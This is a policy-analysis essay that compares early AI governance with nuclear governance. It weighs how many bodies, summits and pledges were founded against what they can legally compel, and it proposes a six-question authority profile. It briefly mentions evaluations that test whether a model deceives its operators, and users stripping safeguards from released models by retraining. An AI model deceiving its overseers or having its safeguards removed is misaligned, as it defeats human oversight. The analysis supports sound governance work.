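# Judging governance speed by bodies founded or by binding powers held

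## The argument from speed and its two yardsticks

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies and agreements through which governments try to influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Because the field is so young, people who write about it look for older technologies to compare it with, and nuclear technology is a common choice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

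One of these comparisons is whether governments responded faster to AI than they did to the atom. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, the UK and US governments announced the first AI safety institutes, technical bodies that test advanced AI models. But the institutes could not order a company to do anything, whereas the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, owned the material it governed. AI governance therefore started early if we count institutions, but it had barely begun if we judge it by what those institutions could lawfully force anyone to do.

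### The argument from speed

The optimistic argument runs on three premises:

1. Nuclear institutions came late. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, dates only from 1957, twelve years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968.
2. The world survived anyway. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.
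3. AI institutions came within about a year of ChatGPT, and before any disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

If all this is right, AI governance is running ahead of a precedent that went tolerably well.

Several writers have defended individual premises of the argument. Axios (2023), reporting on the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, wrote that AI had brought governments together "more quickly and easily" than past debates over controlling technology. On survival, Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, ranked avoiding nuclear war and slowing proliferation among America's greatest achievements. Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*, noted that nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30 by the 1970s. He also thought that people trying to make sense of AI now are no more confused than strategists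 were in the first nuclear decade.

Kissinger and Allison argued, however, that arms control took decades to develop and that AI is spreading too fast for negotiations of that length. Futurism quoted Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as saying that a test-ban treaty took 18 years after Hiroshima and that "We don't have that kind of time today." This is a gap in the argument from speed, because an institution can arrive a decade sooner than its nuclear counterpart and still be too late if the technology moves fast enough.

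The claim that nuclear institutions came late is true of agreement between rival powers but not of national law. According to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, the physicist Alvin Weinberg called for nuclear regulation before a US Senate committee in December 1945, four months after the bombings. CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* notes that the US government proposed UN control of nuclear resources within a year of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, the Baruch Plan. The AI safety institutes of 2023 are national bodies, so their natural counterpart is the AEC, and an optimist who compares them with the IAEA of 1957 is comparing different kinds of institution.

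### The objection: early bodies without legal power

A critic can accept every date above and still object that the early AI bodies had no power to compel anyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised this objection in *Safety first?* (2024), six months after the British institute opened. It wrote that AI safety institutes had no legal power to block a model's release or to attach conditions to it, such as further testing. It compared this to drug trials run to standards set by the manufacturer alone, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval. IAPS, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, was describing the British, American and Japanese institutes rather than criticising them, but it also listed "No regulatory powers" among their basic characteristics. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, extended the complaint to the international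 response to AI, which he found "overwhelmingly non-binding".

Some AI governance was binding, so critics overreach if they say that none of it could compel anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that just before the Bletchley summit, the White House had issued an executive order requiring certain AI companies to disclose information to the government. The Ada Lovelace Institute exempted the European Union and China from its criticism because both had chosen to write binding rules. The objection is sound for the safety institutes, the bodies that optimists most often count.

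### Fissionable material and frontier models

The AEC's position rested partly on physics. An atomic bomb needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress called this fissionable material. The definition covered plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and any other material that the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. It excluded ordinary uranium ore.

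Almost none of this material occurs naturally in usable form. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a bomb-maker must enrich the metal by raising the share of that isotope. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it from spent fuel takes a large chemical plant. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that few states could do either on an industrial scale, and that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border. Nuclear inspectors also work with small, fixed amounts, which PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A government that controls a handful of plants and can account for their output in kilograms has considerable control over who can build a bomb.

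A frontier AI model is much harder to define. Developers make a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips until the program's internal numbers, its weights, give useful results. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government used the word for the cutting edge of AI and acknowledged that its meaning is contested. Hatz ties it to capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that there is no agreed test for whether a model qualifies, so legislators have no equivalent of a specific isotope to use in a legal definition.

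Chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero treat them as a finite physical input, with the United States and China holding more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. The parallel fails once training ends, because the finished model is a file. If a developer publishes it, very little can stop it spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. There is also no fixed quantity of computing power to guard. PRCP calls any such threshold "a moving target", since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

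This only partly excuses the weakness of the AI bodies. Fissionable material was scarce enough for a government to own all of it. Nobody could own AI that way, which explains why AI has no AEC. But it doesn't explain why the British institute had to ask for access, because a law can have force without conferring ownership. A legislature could require a company to hand over a model for testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for that power, along with the power to block a release.

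### Statutes, declarations and voluntary agreements

The institute uses its access to run evaluations. The UK government defined these as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, such as whether a model could help someone develop a chemical weapon or whether it tends to deceive its operators. Evaluations were the first of the institute's three functions, alongside safety research and the exchange of information. According to the founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

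Whether such a body can compel anyone depends on the kind of document that established it. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds even people who never consented to it. The 1946 Act made it unlawful to possess fissionable material without the Commission's authority. Existing owners lost title to theirs and received compensation, whether or not they agreed.

Quartz reported that 28 nations at Bletchley signed a declaration agreeing to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about AI risks. The declaration has diplomatic weight, especially because both the United States and China signed it, but a government that signed and then did nothing would break no law.

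Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised, in voluntary agreements, to give the British institute access to their newest models for pre-deployment testing, meaning tests by an outside body before release. By May 2024, according to press reports cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four had not given the access the British institute requested. It had no legal remedy because the access was voluntary, meaning that a developer grants it by agreement and can withhold it. A developer may not lawfully refuse mandatory access.

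### Two yardsticks, one pair of cases

The founding count is the number of bodies, summits, declarations and pledges that governments and companies create in a period, whatever their powers. Binding authority is the power under law to require, forbid or stop something, with a consequence for refusal.

The US government created the AEC about a year after Hiroshima drew public attention to nuclear weapons, and the British government created its AI institute about a year after ChatGPT did the same for AI, so they are level at one body each. The rest of the founding record favours AI. Congress created the AEC eight years after the discovery of fission and after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, while the British institute opened before any comparable disaster. The nuclear count could also include the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), which the UN set up in January 1946 to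 propose international control. But within about a week in the autumn of 2023, governments also produced a second AI institute, in Washington, as well as the Bletchley Declaration, plans for an international scientific panel and a G7 code of conduct for AI companies.

The ranking of the two bodies reverses when the measure is binding authority. The AEC held title to all fissionable material under US jurisdiction and owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The British institute had only a promise of access, because no law required developers to let it in or punished those that kept it out.

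Counting foundings has some merit, because a body without powers may acquire them or build the expertise that a later regulator needs. RUSI, in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, credits the 1955 Geneva conference, a meeting for sharing technical knowledge, with helping to create an international forum for nuclear governance at the height of the Cold War. The UK government likewise expected its institute's findings to inform later regulation. But the count does not change when such hopes are disappointed. The founding count for 2023 remains the same even though, as Chesterman points out, within two years Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes and the 2025 summit had dropped "AI Safety" for "AI Action".

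Judging by binding powers also leaves out how the holder uses them. A government can have near-total legal control of a technology at home while racing to build more of it. The 1946 Act directed the AEC to produce fissionable material as well as control it, and that material went into a growing American arsenal. The Act could not bind the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb by 1949.

### What the choice of yardstick cannot settle

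One premise of the argument from speed is that AI governance is early. This is defensible when judged by when bodies were founded, but it fails for the safety institutes when judged by binding authority. Anyone defending the premise on that second measure has to identify another body that holds the legal power.

The choice of yardstick has no bearing on the premise that the nuclear outcome shows dangerous technology to be manageable, because two people could agree on every clause of the 1946 Act and still disagree about what that outcome shows. The online post *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes two camps. One concludes from the near misses that humans cannot be trusted with such things, while the other infers from the absence of nuclear use since 1945 that humanity handles danger rather well.

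Allison's evidence shows how hard it is to choose between luck and good management. He reports that Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If it was even, a badly managed world would have survived the crisis half the time and a perfectly managed one every time. Survival is therefore only modest evidence of good management, since it can at most double the odds in its favour. Surviving more crises at similar odds would strengthen that evidence, and anyone who still credited luck would have to believe in a great deal of it. Allison credits both "grace and good fortune" and wise statecraft.

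The argument from speed also assumes that nuclear history is the right comparison, which is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Klyman and Piliero also find the differences between the two technologies more significant than the similarities. Hatz replies that a comparison can be instructive precisely where the cases differ, for example by showing that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. A reader who sides with the sceptics has no reason to care whether AI governance is ahead of the nuclear schedule, but can still ask what an AI body can compel others to do.

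## Counting bodies, summits, declarations and pledges

### Choosing what to count

A founding count requires deciding what counts as one item, which months to cover and which countries to include. Depending on the unit chosen, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 could count as anything from one item to six. It was a single two-day meeting, but *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) lists three outcome documents: a declaration by leaders, its annex and a statement by ministers. The hosts also announced a set of company pledges, and governments announced an international network of safety institutes. The table below has a separate row for each summit, each declaration (with any annex) and each pledge. It dates the network from November 2024, when its members first met.

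The table starts with the Bletchley summit in November 2023. An earlier start would add the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023 and the G7 code of conduct, which came out two days before the summit opened. A count based on membership of the international network also misses China, which does not belong to it. Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) mentions a Chinese "AI Safety Network" that was already under way. For lack of founding dates, the table omits the Chinese network and the German and Israeli institutes that Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places in a second wave.

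Renamed bodies are the hardest to count. A renamed body should not count as a new one if its host, staff and work stay the same. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, existing programmes carried on unchanged, so the change should not add to the number of bodies founded.

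But the same rule, applied without exceptions, would exclude the world's first AI safety institute. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that dated from April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute* (2023), and it kept the taskforce's chair. It is in the table because the government made a temporary team permanent, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* put it. Its change of name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 does not add to the count. Kore and Dhawan report that the government also removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, but the institute carried on.

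The American case is closer. In June 2025, NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the US institute, presented plans to "reform" it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Elsewhere NIST describes the institute as "re-established", which sounds like a founding. According to the US Department of Commerce, the centre also had a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But it stayed inside NIST and kept the job of evaluating models. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

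A network of existing bodies gives governments a channel to one another but no additional team of testers, so it is debatable whether to count it as a separate body. The same is true of a unit inside a larger body, such as the EU's AI Safety Unit, which is part of a regulator, the AI Office. Counting or excluding them is defensible if whoever does the count states the choice and applies it consistently.

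The record should also include closures, because otherwise the total can only rise. The table contains no outright closures, but it includes a body with an expiry date. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has 120 days to make recommendations, though the White House may extend that period. Dormancy is harder to spot. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the US institute's consortium grew to about 280 members while NIST published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. A body can also lose senior officials without closing. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House.

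### AI bodies, summits and pledges, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Who | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | UK (host) | Summit |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| Nov 2023 | Agreement on testing before release | 10 countries, the EU, 8 companies | Pledge |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Institute | UK | Institute |
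| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Institute | US | Institute |
| Feb 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Japan | Institute |
| Feb 2024 | AI Office | EU | Regulator |
| May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and UK (hosts) | Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with annex | 10 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, others later | Pledge |
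| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Singapore | Institute |
| Nov 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 9 countries and the EU | Network |
| Nov 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | Institute |
| Nov 2024 | AI Safety Institute | South Korea | Institute |
| Jan 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | France | Institute |
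| Jan 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced) | India | Institute |
| Feb 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | France and India (chairs) | Summit |
| Feb 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, without the UK and US | Declaration |
| Feb 2025 | Institute for environmental uses of AI (announced) | Brazil | Other body |
| Feb 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute | UK | Renaming |
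| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | US | Renaming |
| Nov 2025 | AI Safety Institute (announced) | Australia | Institute |
| Dec 2025 | Network drops "AI Safety Institutes" from its name | 9 countries and the EU | Renaming |
| Feb 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India (host) | Summit |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | More than 80 countries | Declaration |
| Sept 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump and 6 companies | Pledge |
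| Oct 2026 | Super Intelligence Force, for 120 days | US | Temporary body |
| By Oct 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | US | Renaming |
| Oct 2026 | AI Biosecurity Lab (announced) | UK | Other body |

The declarations mostly state shared intent. At Seoul, leaders affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI. States resolved in the ministerial statement to support further reports on AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris text called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable, and the New Delhi text called for it to be secure and trustworthy.

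The same participants also appear repeatedly in the list. The same ten countries and the EU joined both the Bletchley testing agreement and, six months later, the Seoul Declaration. Most of them also joined the network, as did Kenya, but Germany and Italy did not.

### What the companies promised

At Bletchley, companies agreed to "deepen" government access to their future models before release. Infosecurity Magazine counts eight companies but lists nine names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total is eight only if Google and its subsidiary DeepMind count as one.

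All eight signed again at Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the other eight original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

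The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI governance documents. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, meaning a written policy on severe risks, before the Paris summit. In it the company would:

- assess the risks of a model across its life, including before release;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
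- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- say what it would do if a model reached them.

"In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report publicly on how they carried it out, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They would share withheld details with their home governments "as appropriate".

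The promise to stop is serious, but each company sets its own threshold for stopping. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons. A company close to its threshold could therefore revise it rather than halt. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said in the government's release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

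President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

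1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and oversees the repairs.

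Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord is voluntary, though its text says that codifying the steps in law "may make sense" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both comply after very different audits. Basu (2026) summarized one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

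Five of the six companies had been among the original signatories at Seoul. The accord was stricter on outside evaluation, which the Seoul pledge had left to be used "as appropriate". But none of the four layers includes a promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot reduce. A founding count records each of the two pledges as one, whatever its terms.

### Nine bodies or thirteen

Suppose two people count the AI bodies that governments founded in the 38 months the table covers. One uses a narrow rule. She counts one for each country that opened or announced a body dedicated to testing advanced AI, and ignores renamings, networks, regulators and temporary bodies. She gets nine: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia.

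The other counts every official body responsible for advanced AI that a government presented as newly created or re-established. He accepts the same nine and adds the EU AI Office, the international network, CAISI (because NIST says "re-established") and the Super Intelligence Force, for a total of thirteen. Both leave out the Brazilian institute, which focuses on environmental uses of AI, and the British AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

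Adding the table's four summits, five declarations and three pledges brings the founding count to 21 under the narrow rule and 25 under the broad one. The narrow rule better shows how many governments are building the capacity to test a model. The broad rule captures more institutional activity, including bodies that do no testing. It would be unfair to use the broad rule for AI and the narrow one for atomic energy, because the narrow rule would exclude an international body such as UNAEC.

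Published counts of AI safety institutes depend on what qualifies as one. In October 2024, Iyer wrote that seven jurisdictions had "some version" of an institute, while the IAPS report he was describing put only three in its first wave, which IAPS limited to bodies that used the name. Iyer's seven included France, which did not launch its institute until January 2025. Earlier in 2024, *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI site, had said that France was yet to announce a dedicated body.

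Public databases have their own counting rules. The OECD's policy navigator collects AI initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Its entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) treats the British institute as one initiative with a start year of 2023. The earlier taskforce and the later renaming appear in the description but don't add to the total. The entry dates the renaming to January 2025, while Kore and Dhawan tie it to a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The entry was added in July 2026, so anyone who counts from the navigator should record the download date.

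AGORA's editors mark the Seoul commitments as "proposed" and "not yet enacted". Those labels suit a bill before a legislature, but a company pledge is complete once the companies have agreed to it. A researcher who filtered the archive for enacted documents would miss the Seoul commitments.

### The case for counting

Counting foundings requires only press releases and a spreadsheet, and another person using the same rules should reach the same total. The count can also reveal patterns that are easy to miss in the news. Eight of the nine institutes on the narrow list were founded in the 15 months between November 2023 and January 2025. The table lists only one more, Australia's, in the following 23 months. Even if the table omits a few, founding slowed markedly while AI systems were improving quickly.

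The count also shows where governments have put attention, money and people. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release from Australian campaigners who wanted a similar institute, put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, which suggests that it still cares about the institute's work.

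Institutes also make it easier for governments to work together. The OECD article describes British and American plans for joint tests and staff exchanges, and a British partnership with Canada that includes sharing computing resources. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members have also completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing a benchmark and making results comparable. This work is modest, but it would be much harder if governments had no staff to send to meetings.

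### Density and intensity

A count of bodies founded measures what policy researchers call density. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2012), in *Regulatory Policy Outputs and Impacts*, distinguished the density of policy in a field, which is the number of policies and instruments a government has adopted, from its intensity, which is how strict they are and how widely they apply. For example, setting a limit for a previously unregulated air pollutant increases density, while halving an existing limit increases intensity.

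*Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) tries to combine the number of policies with their strength. It scores each policy on its objectives, scope, integration with other policies, budget, implementation and monitoring, then adds up the scores. If each policy scores between 0 and 1, a country with ten weak policies at 0.2 gets a total of 2, the same as a country with four stronger ones at 0.5. A plain count would put the first country far ahead. The OECD's framework for measuring climate action also scores the stringency of each policy, on a scale from 0 to 10.

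The founding count measures density. An intensity score could supplement it but would be less repeatable. Scorers would have to decide, for example, whether the Seoul promise to halt a dangerous model outweighs the outside audit in the White House Accord, and reasonable people would disagree.

Intensity is also different from binding authority. Under the Seoul promise, a company may have to abandon a model that was expensive to train, but the promise is voluntary. A legal duty to file a one-page form involves very little work, but a company cannot lawfully refuse it. An index that combined intensity with binding authority might give both the same middling score, so legal power is better assessed separately.

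### Form without function

A less charitable explanation for a rising count is that governments copy one another's institutions for appearance's sake. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) calls this isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful institution without being able to do its job. The term comes from biology, where some harmless snakes have the colours of venomous ones. The paper is about economic development, where a government could satisfy foreign donors by passing a model law or opening an agency, whether or not its officials could carry out the work.

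The spread of AI safety institutes fits the first half of this description. Within 15 months of Bletchley, governments on three continents had adopted a similar model, often with the same name. This is mimicry only if the copies don't work. The British institute is not a sham regulator, because it never claimed to regulate. The relevant evidence is whether it has the staff and access to test models.

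The charge is more plausible where money is short. Kore and Dhawan report critics' warning that institutes in poorer countries could become token members of the network if they lack funding and technical capacity. When they wrote, some members had no institute, yet a count of members gives each of them the same weight as the UK.

Pledges can be empty in the same way, because a company that does not fulfil one still counts as a signatory. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, named six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published their promised safety frameworks: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It added that IBM, another signatory, had only summarised its existing practices.

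## Establishing what a body can legally compel

A company that signed the Seoul commitments and then failed to publish its safety framework broke no law, and no official could order it to publish. A researcher has to read the law behind a body to find out whether it can compel companies to act, because names and press releases are unreliable evidence. An official "commission" may only give advice, and a privacy regulator that few people associate with AI may be able to take a chatbot offline. An authority profile lists the answers to six questions about what one body can lawfully do.

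### Six questions and where to find the answers

1. What law gives the power? The founding document may be a statute, a treaty, an executive order or just a ministerial announcement. An announcement confers no power over anyone outside government, so most of the later answers will then be no.
2. Whom does the law bind? The sections on definitions and scope set the territory, any size threshold and the exemptions. They also fix the subject. A law on personal data may be strict with AI companies and have nothing to do with weapons.
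3. Can the body compel information, entry to premises or access to a model? The answer is in the part of the law on investigative powers. If the only source is an agreement with the developer, access is voluntary, however often the developer has granted it.
4. Can the body stop an activity or attach conditions to it? Look in the part on orders and licences, and check whether the body can act by itself or has to persuade a court.
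5. What penalty follows refusal? A penalties section may punish the underlying offence, such as selling an unsafe product, without punishing a company that ignores the regulator. Only a penalty for disobeying the body counts here.
6. Who can withdraw the power, and how easily? A president can cancel an executive order alone, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. For a treaty, the answer is in the withdrawal clause.

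Taking the questions in this order saves work, since a body with no legal basis cannot impose a lawful penalty. For comparisons between bodies, each answer can also carry a mark from 0 to 2:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Pledge, declaration or announcement | Executive order or decree | Statute or binding treaty |
| Whom it binds | Volunteers only | Some of those who carry on the activity | Everyone who carries it on in the jurisdiction |
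| Compelled access | None | Information and documents | Also entry to premises, or the model or material itself |
| Power to stop | None | Conditions only, or a stop through a court | Its own order to stop |
| Penalties | None | Small or fixed fines | Fines that grow with turnover, or prison |
| Ease of withdrawal | The bound party can leave at will | A government can revoke it alone, or leave on notice | Only new legislation can remove it |

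The marks describe the text of the law on a stated date, so a bill doesn't count. Where the text is ambiguous, "unclear" is better than a guess. Each mark should also have the answer written beside it in words, with the section of the law it came from, so that someone else can check it.

### Four dates for every power

A profile needs four dates: when a government founded the body, when a legislature enacted the power, when the power took effect, and when the body first used it.

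A law's adoption and the date it takes effect can be far apart. The EU adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, but the law applied only from May 2018. A 2017 profile of a European privacy regulator should have listed its GDPR powers as "enacted, not in effect", because companies did not yet have to comply with the new rules. Legislatures can also postpone or amend a law before it takes effect, so recording a power early would credit the regulator with something it might never hold.

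A power that is in effect but unused is harder to interpret. Companies may be obeying because they expect the regulator to use it, or the regulator may lack the staff or the will to do so. Reading the law does not reveal which is true, and no court has ruled on how far the power extends. The right entry is "in effect, not used", and the mark stays the same because it measures only the law.

One body can need several sets of dates. A regulator may demand documents for years before it imposes its first fine.

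### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists faced a similar problem with treaties, many of which sound stricter than they are. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, divided the legal character of an arrangement into three properties:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids.
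- Delegation is how far the parties have authorised someone else, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are all matters of degree. Obligation runs from an unconditional duty down to an explicit statement that nobody intends to be bound. The least precise rules are so vague that nobody can tell whether a party is complying. Delegation has two scales. The one for disputes runs from courts down to political bargaining, and the one for making and carrying out rules runs from binding regulations with central enforcement down to a forum for negotiations.

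Abbott and colleagues rate each property as high or low, which gives eight combinations. They rank these roughly from hard law to no law at all, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least. American–Soviet arms control treaties rank near the top, with high obligation and precision but low delegation. The G7 ranks at the bottom because it is low on all three. The Seoul company pledges would also be low on obligation and delegation.

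The ranking is less certain in the middle. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, while Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development, was detailed but not binding. Abbott and colleagues decline to say without further detail which is more legalized, and warn that their table "should be read indicatively, not as a strict ordering."

The scale excludes compliance by design. If compliance were part of the definition, nobody could use the scale to test whether legal rules produce it. An authority profile has to stay separate from evidence of control in practice for the same reason. The scale also excludes the content and strictness of the rules, so a binding treaty that requires very little can score well.

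The scheme's main weakness for AI and nuclear bodies is that its delegation scale does not distinguish inspectors who can enter a plant from officials who read what a government sends them. The scale does separate monitoring with publicity from confidential monitoring. The third question of the profile covers access.

The sixth question draws more on this scheme, because Abbott and colleagues treat an escape clause as weakening an obligation. They note that most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. The clause lets a state withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

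The profile has no separate question about precision, because the effect of precision depends on who interprets the rule. The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, is vague, but strong courts apply it, and the vagueness gives them more room to interpret it. When the parties interpret a vague rule themselves, they can read it to suit their interests. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision indicates a high level of legalization but may indicate a low level of delegation. Adding the two together would therefore count precision both for and against a body's power.

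### Indices of international authority

A second line of research scores whole organisations. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) divides an organisation's authority into delegation, in which states hand tasks to an international agent such as a permanent secretariat, and pooling, in which they take decisions collectively and may lose their national vetoes. The two can vary separately, so an organisation might have a powerful secretariat while every member keeps its veto.

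*Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) quantifies the authority of international organisations. Its coding scheme has 34 items, each with a limited set of possible answers, and produces between 57 and 134 observations a year for each organisation. The items cover six kinds of decision: making policy, reforming the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members that fail to pay, admitting members and suspending them. Hooghe and colleagues combine the answers into one score for delegation and another for pooling.

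The current dataset covers 76 organisations from 1950 to 2019. According to its release notes, a coding error affected some delegation scores in version 2, and users should use version 4 instead. Any figure taken from a published index therefore needs a version number beside it.

The index shows how an organisation changes from year to year, which a single profile cannot do. But it excludes national agencies, and none of its six areas is inspection, so an international body that gained the right to enter nuclear plants might not score any higher. A rival index, *The International Authority Database*, comes closer to measuring such powers, because it lets users find organisations with weak provisions for monitoring and enforcement. It too covers only international organisations, so neither index could score the AEC or a national AI institute.

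### Why the six marks should not be added up

Suppose a country has two AI regulators. The Fines Bureau gets its powers from a statute, covers every developer and can impose enormous fines, but it has no right to see a model. The Model Inspectorate gets its powers from a government decree and covers only some developers. Its fines are small, but it can test any model those developers build.

| Question | Fines Bureau | Model Inspectorate |
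|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 | 1 |
| Whom it binds | 2 | 1 |
| Compelled access | 0 | 2 |
| Power to stop | 1 | 1 |
| Penalties | 2 | 1 |
| Ease of withdrawal | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so adding the two is misleading because it lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of the other. The Bureau scores comfortably higher than the Inspectorate on the sum, but a developer covered by both that has hidden a model's dangerous capability could face a lower expected fine from the Bureau. If the Bureau's fine is €100 million but it has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about the model, the expected fine is €1 million. If the Inspectorate can fine only €10 million but has a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem, the expected fine is €5 million.

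Giving access more weight does not solve this. If access counts double, the two bodies tie at 9. If it counts triple, the Inspectorate leads 11 to 9. The ranking then depends on a weight that somebody has to choose, and neither law specifies one.

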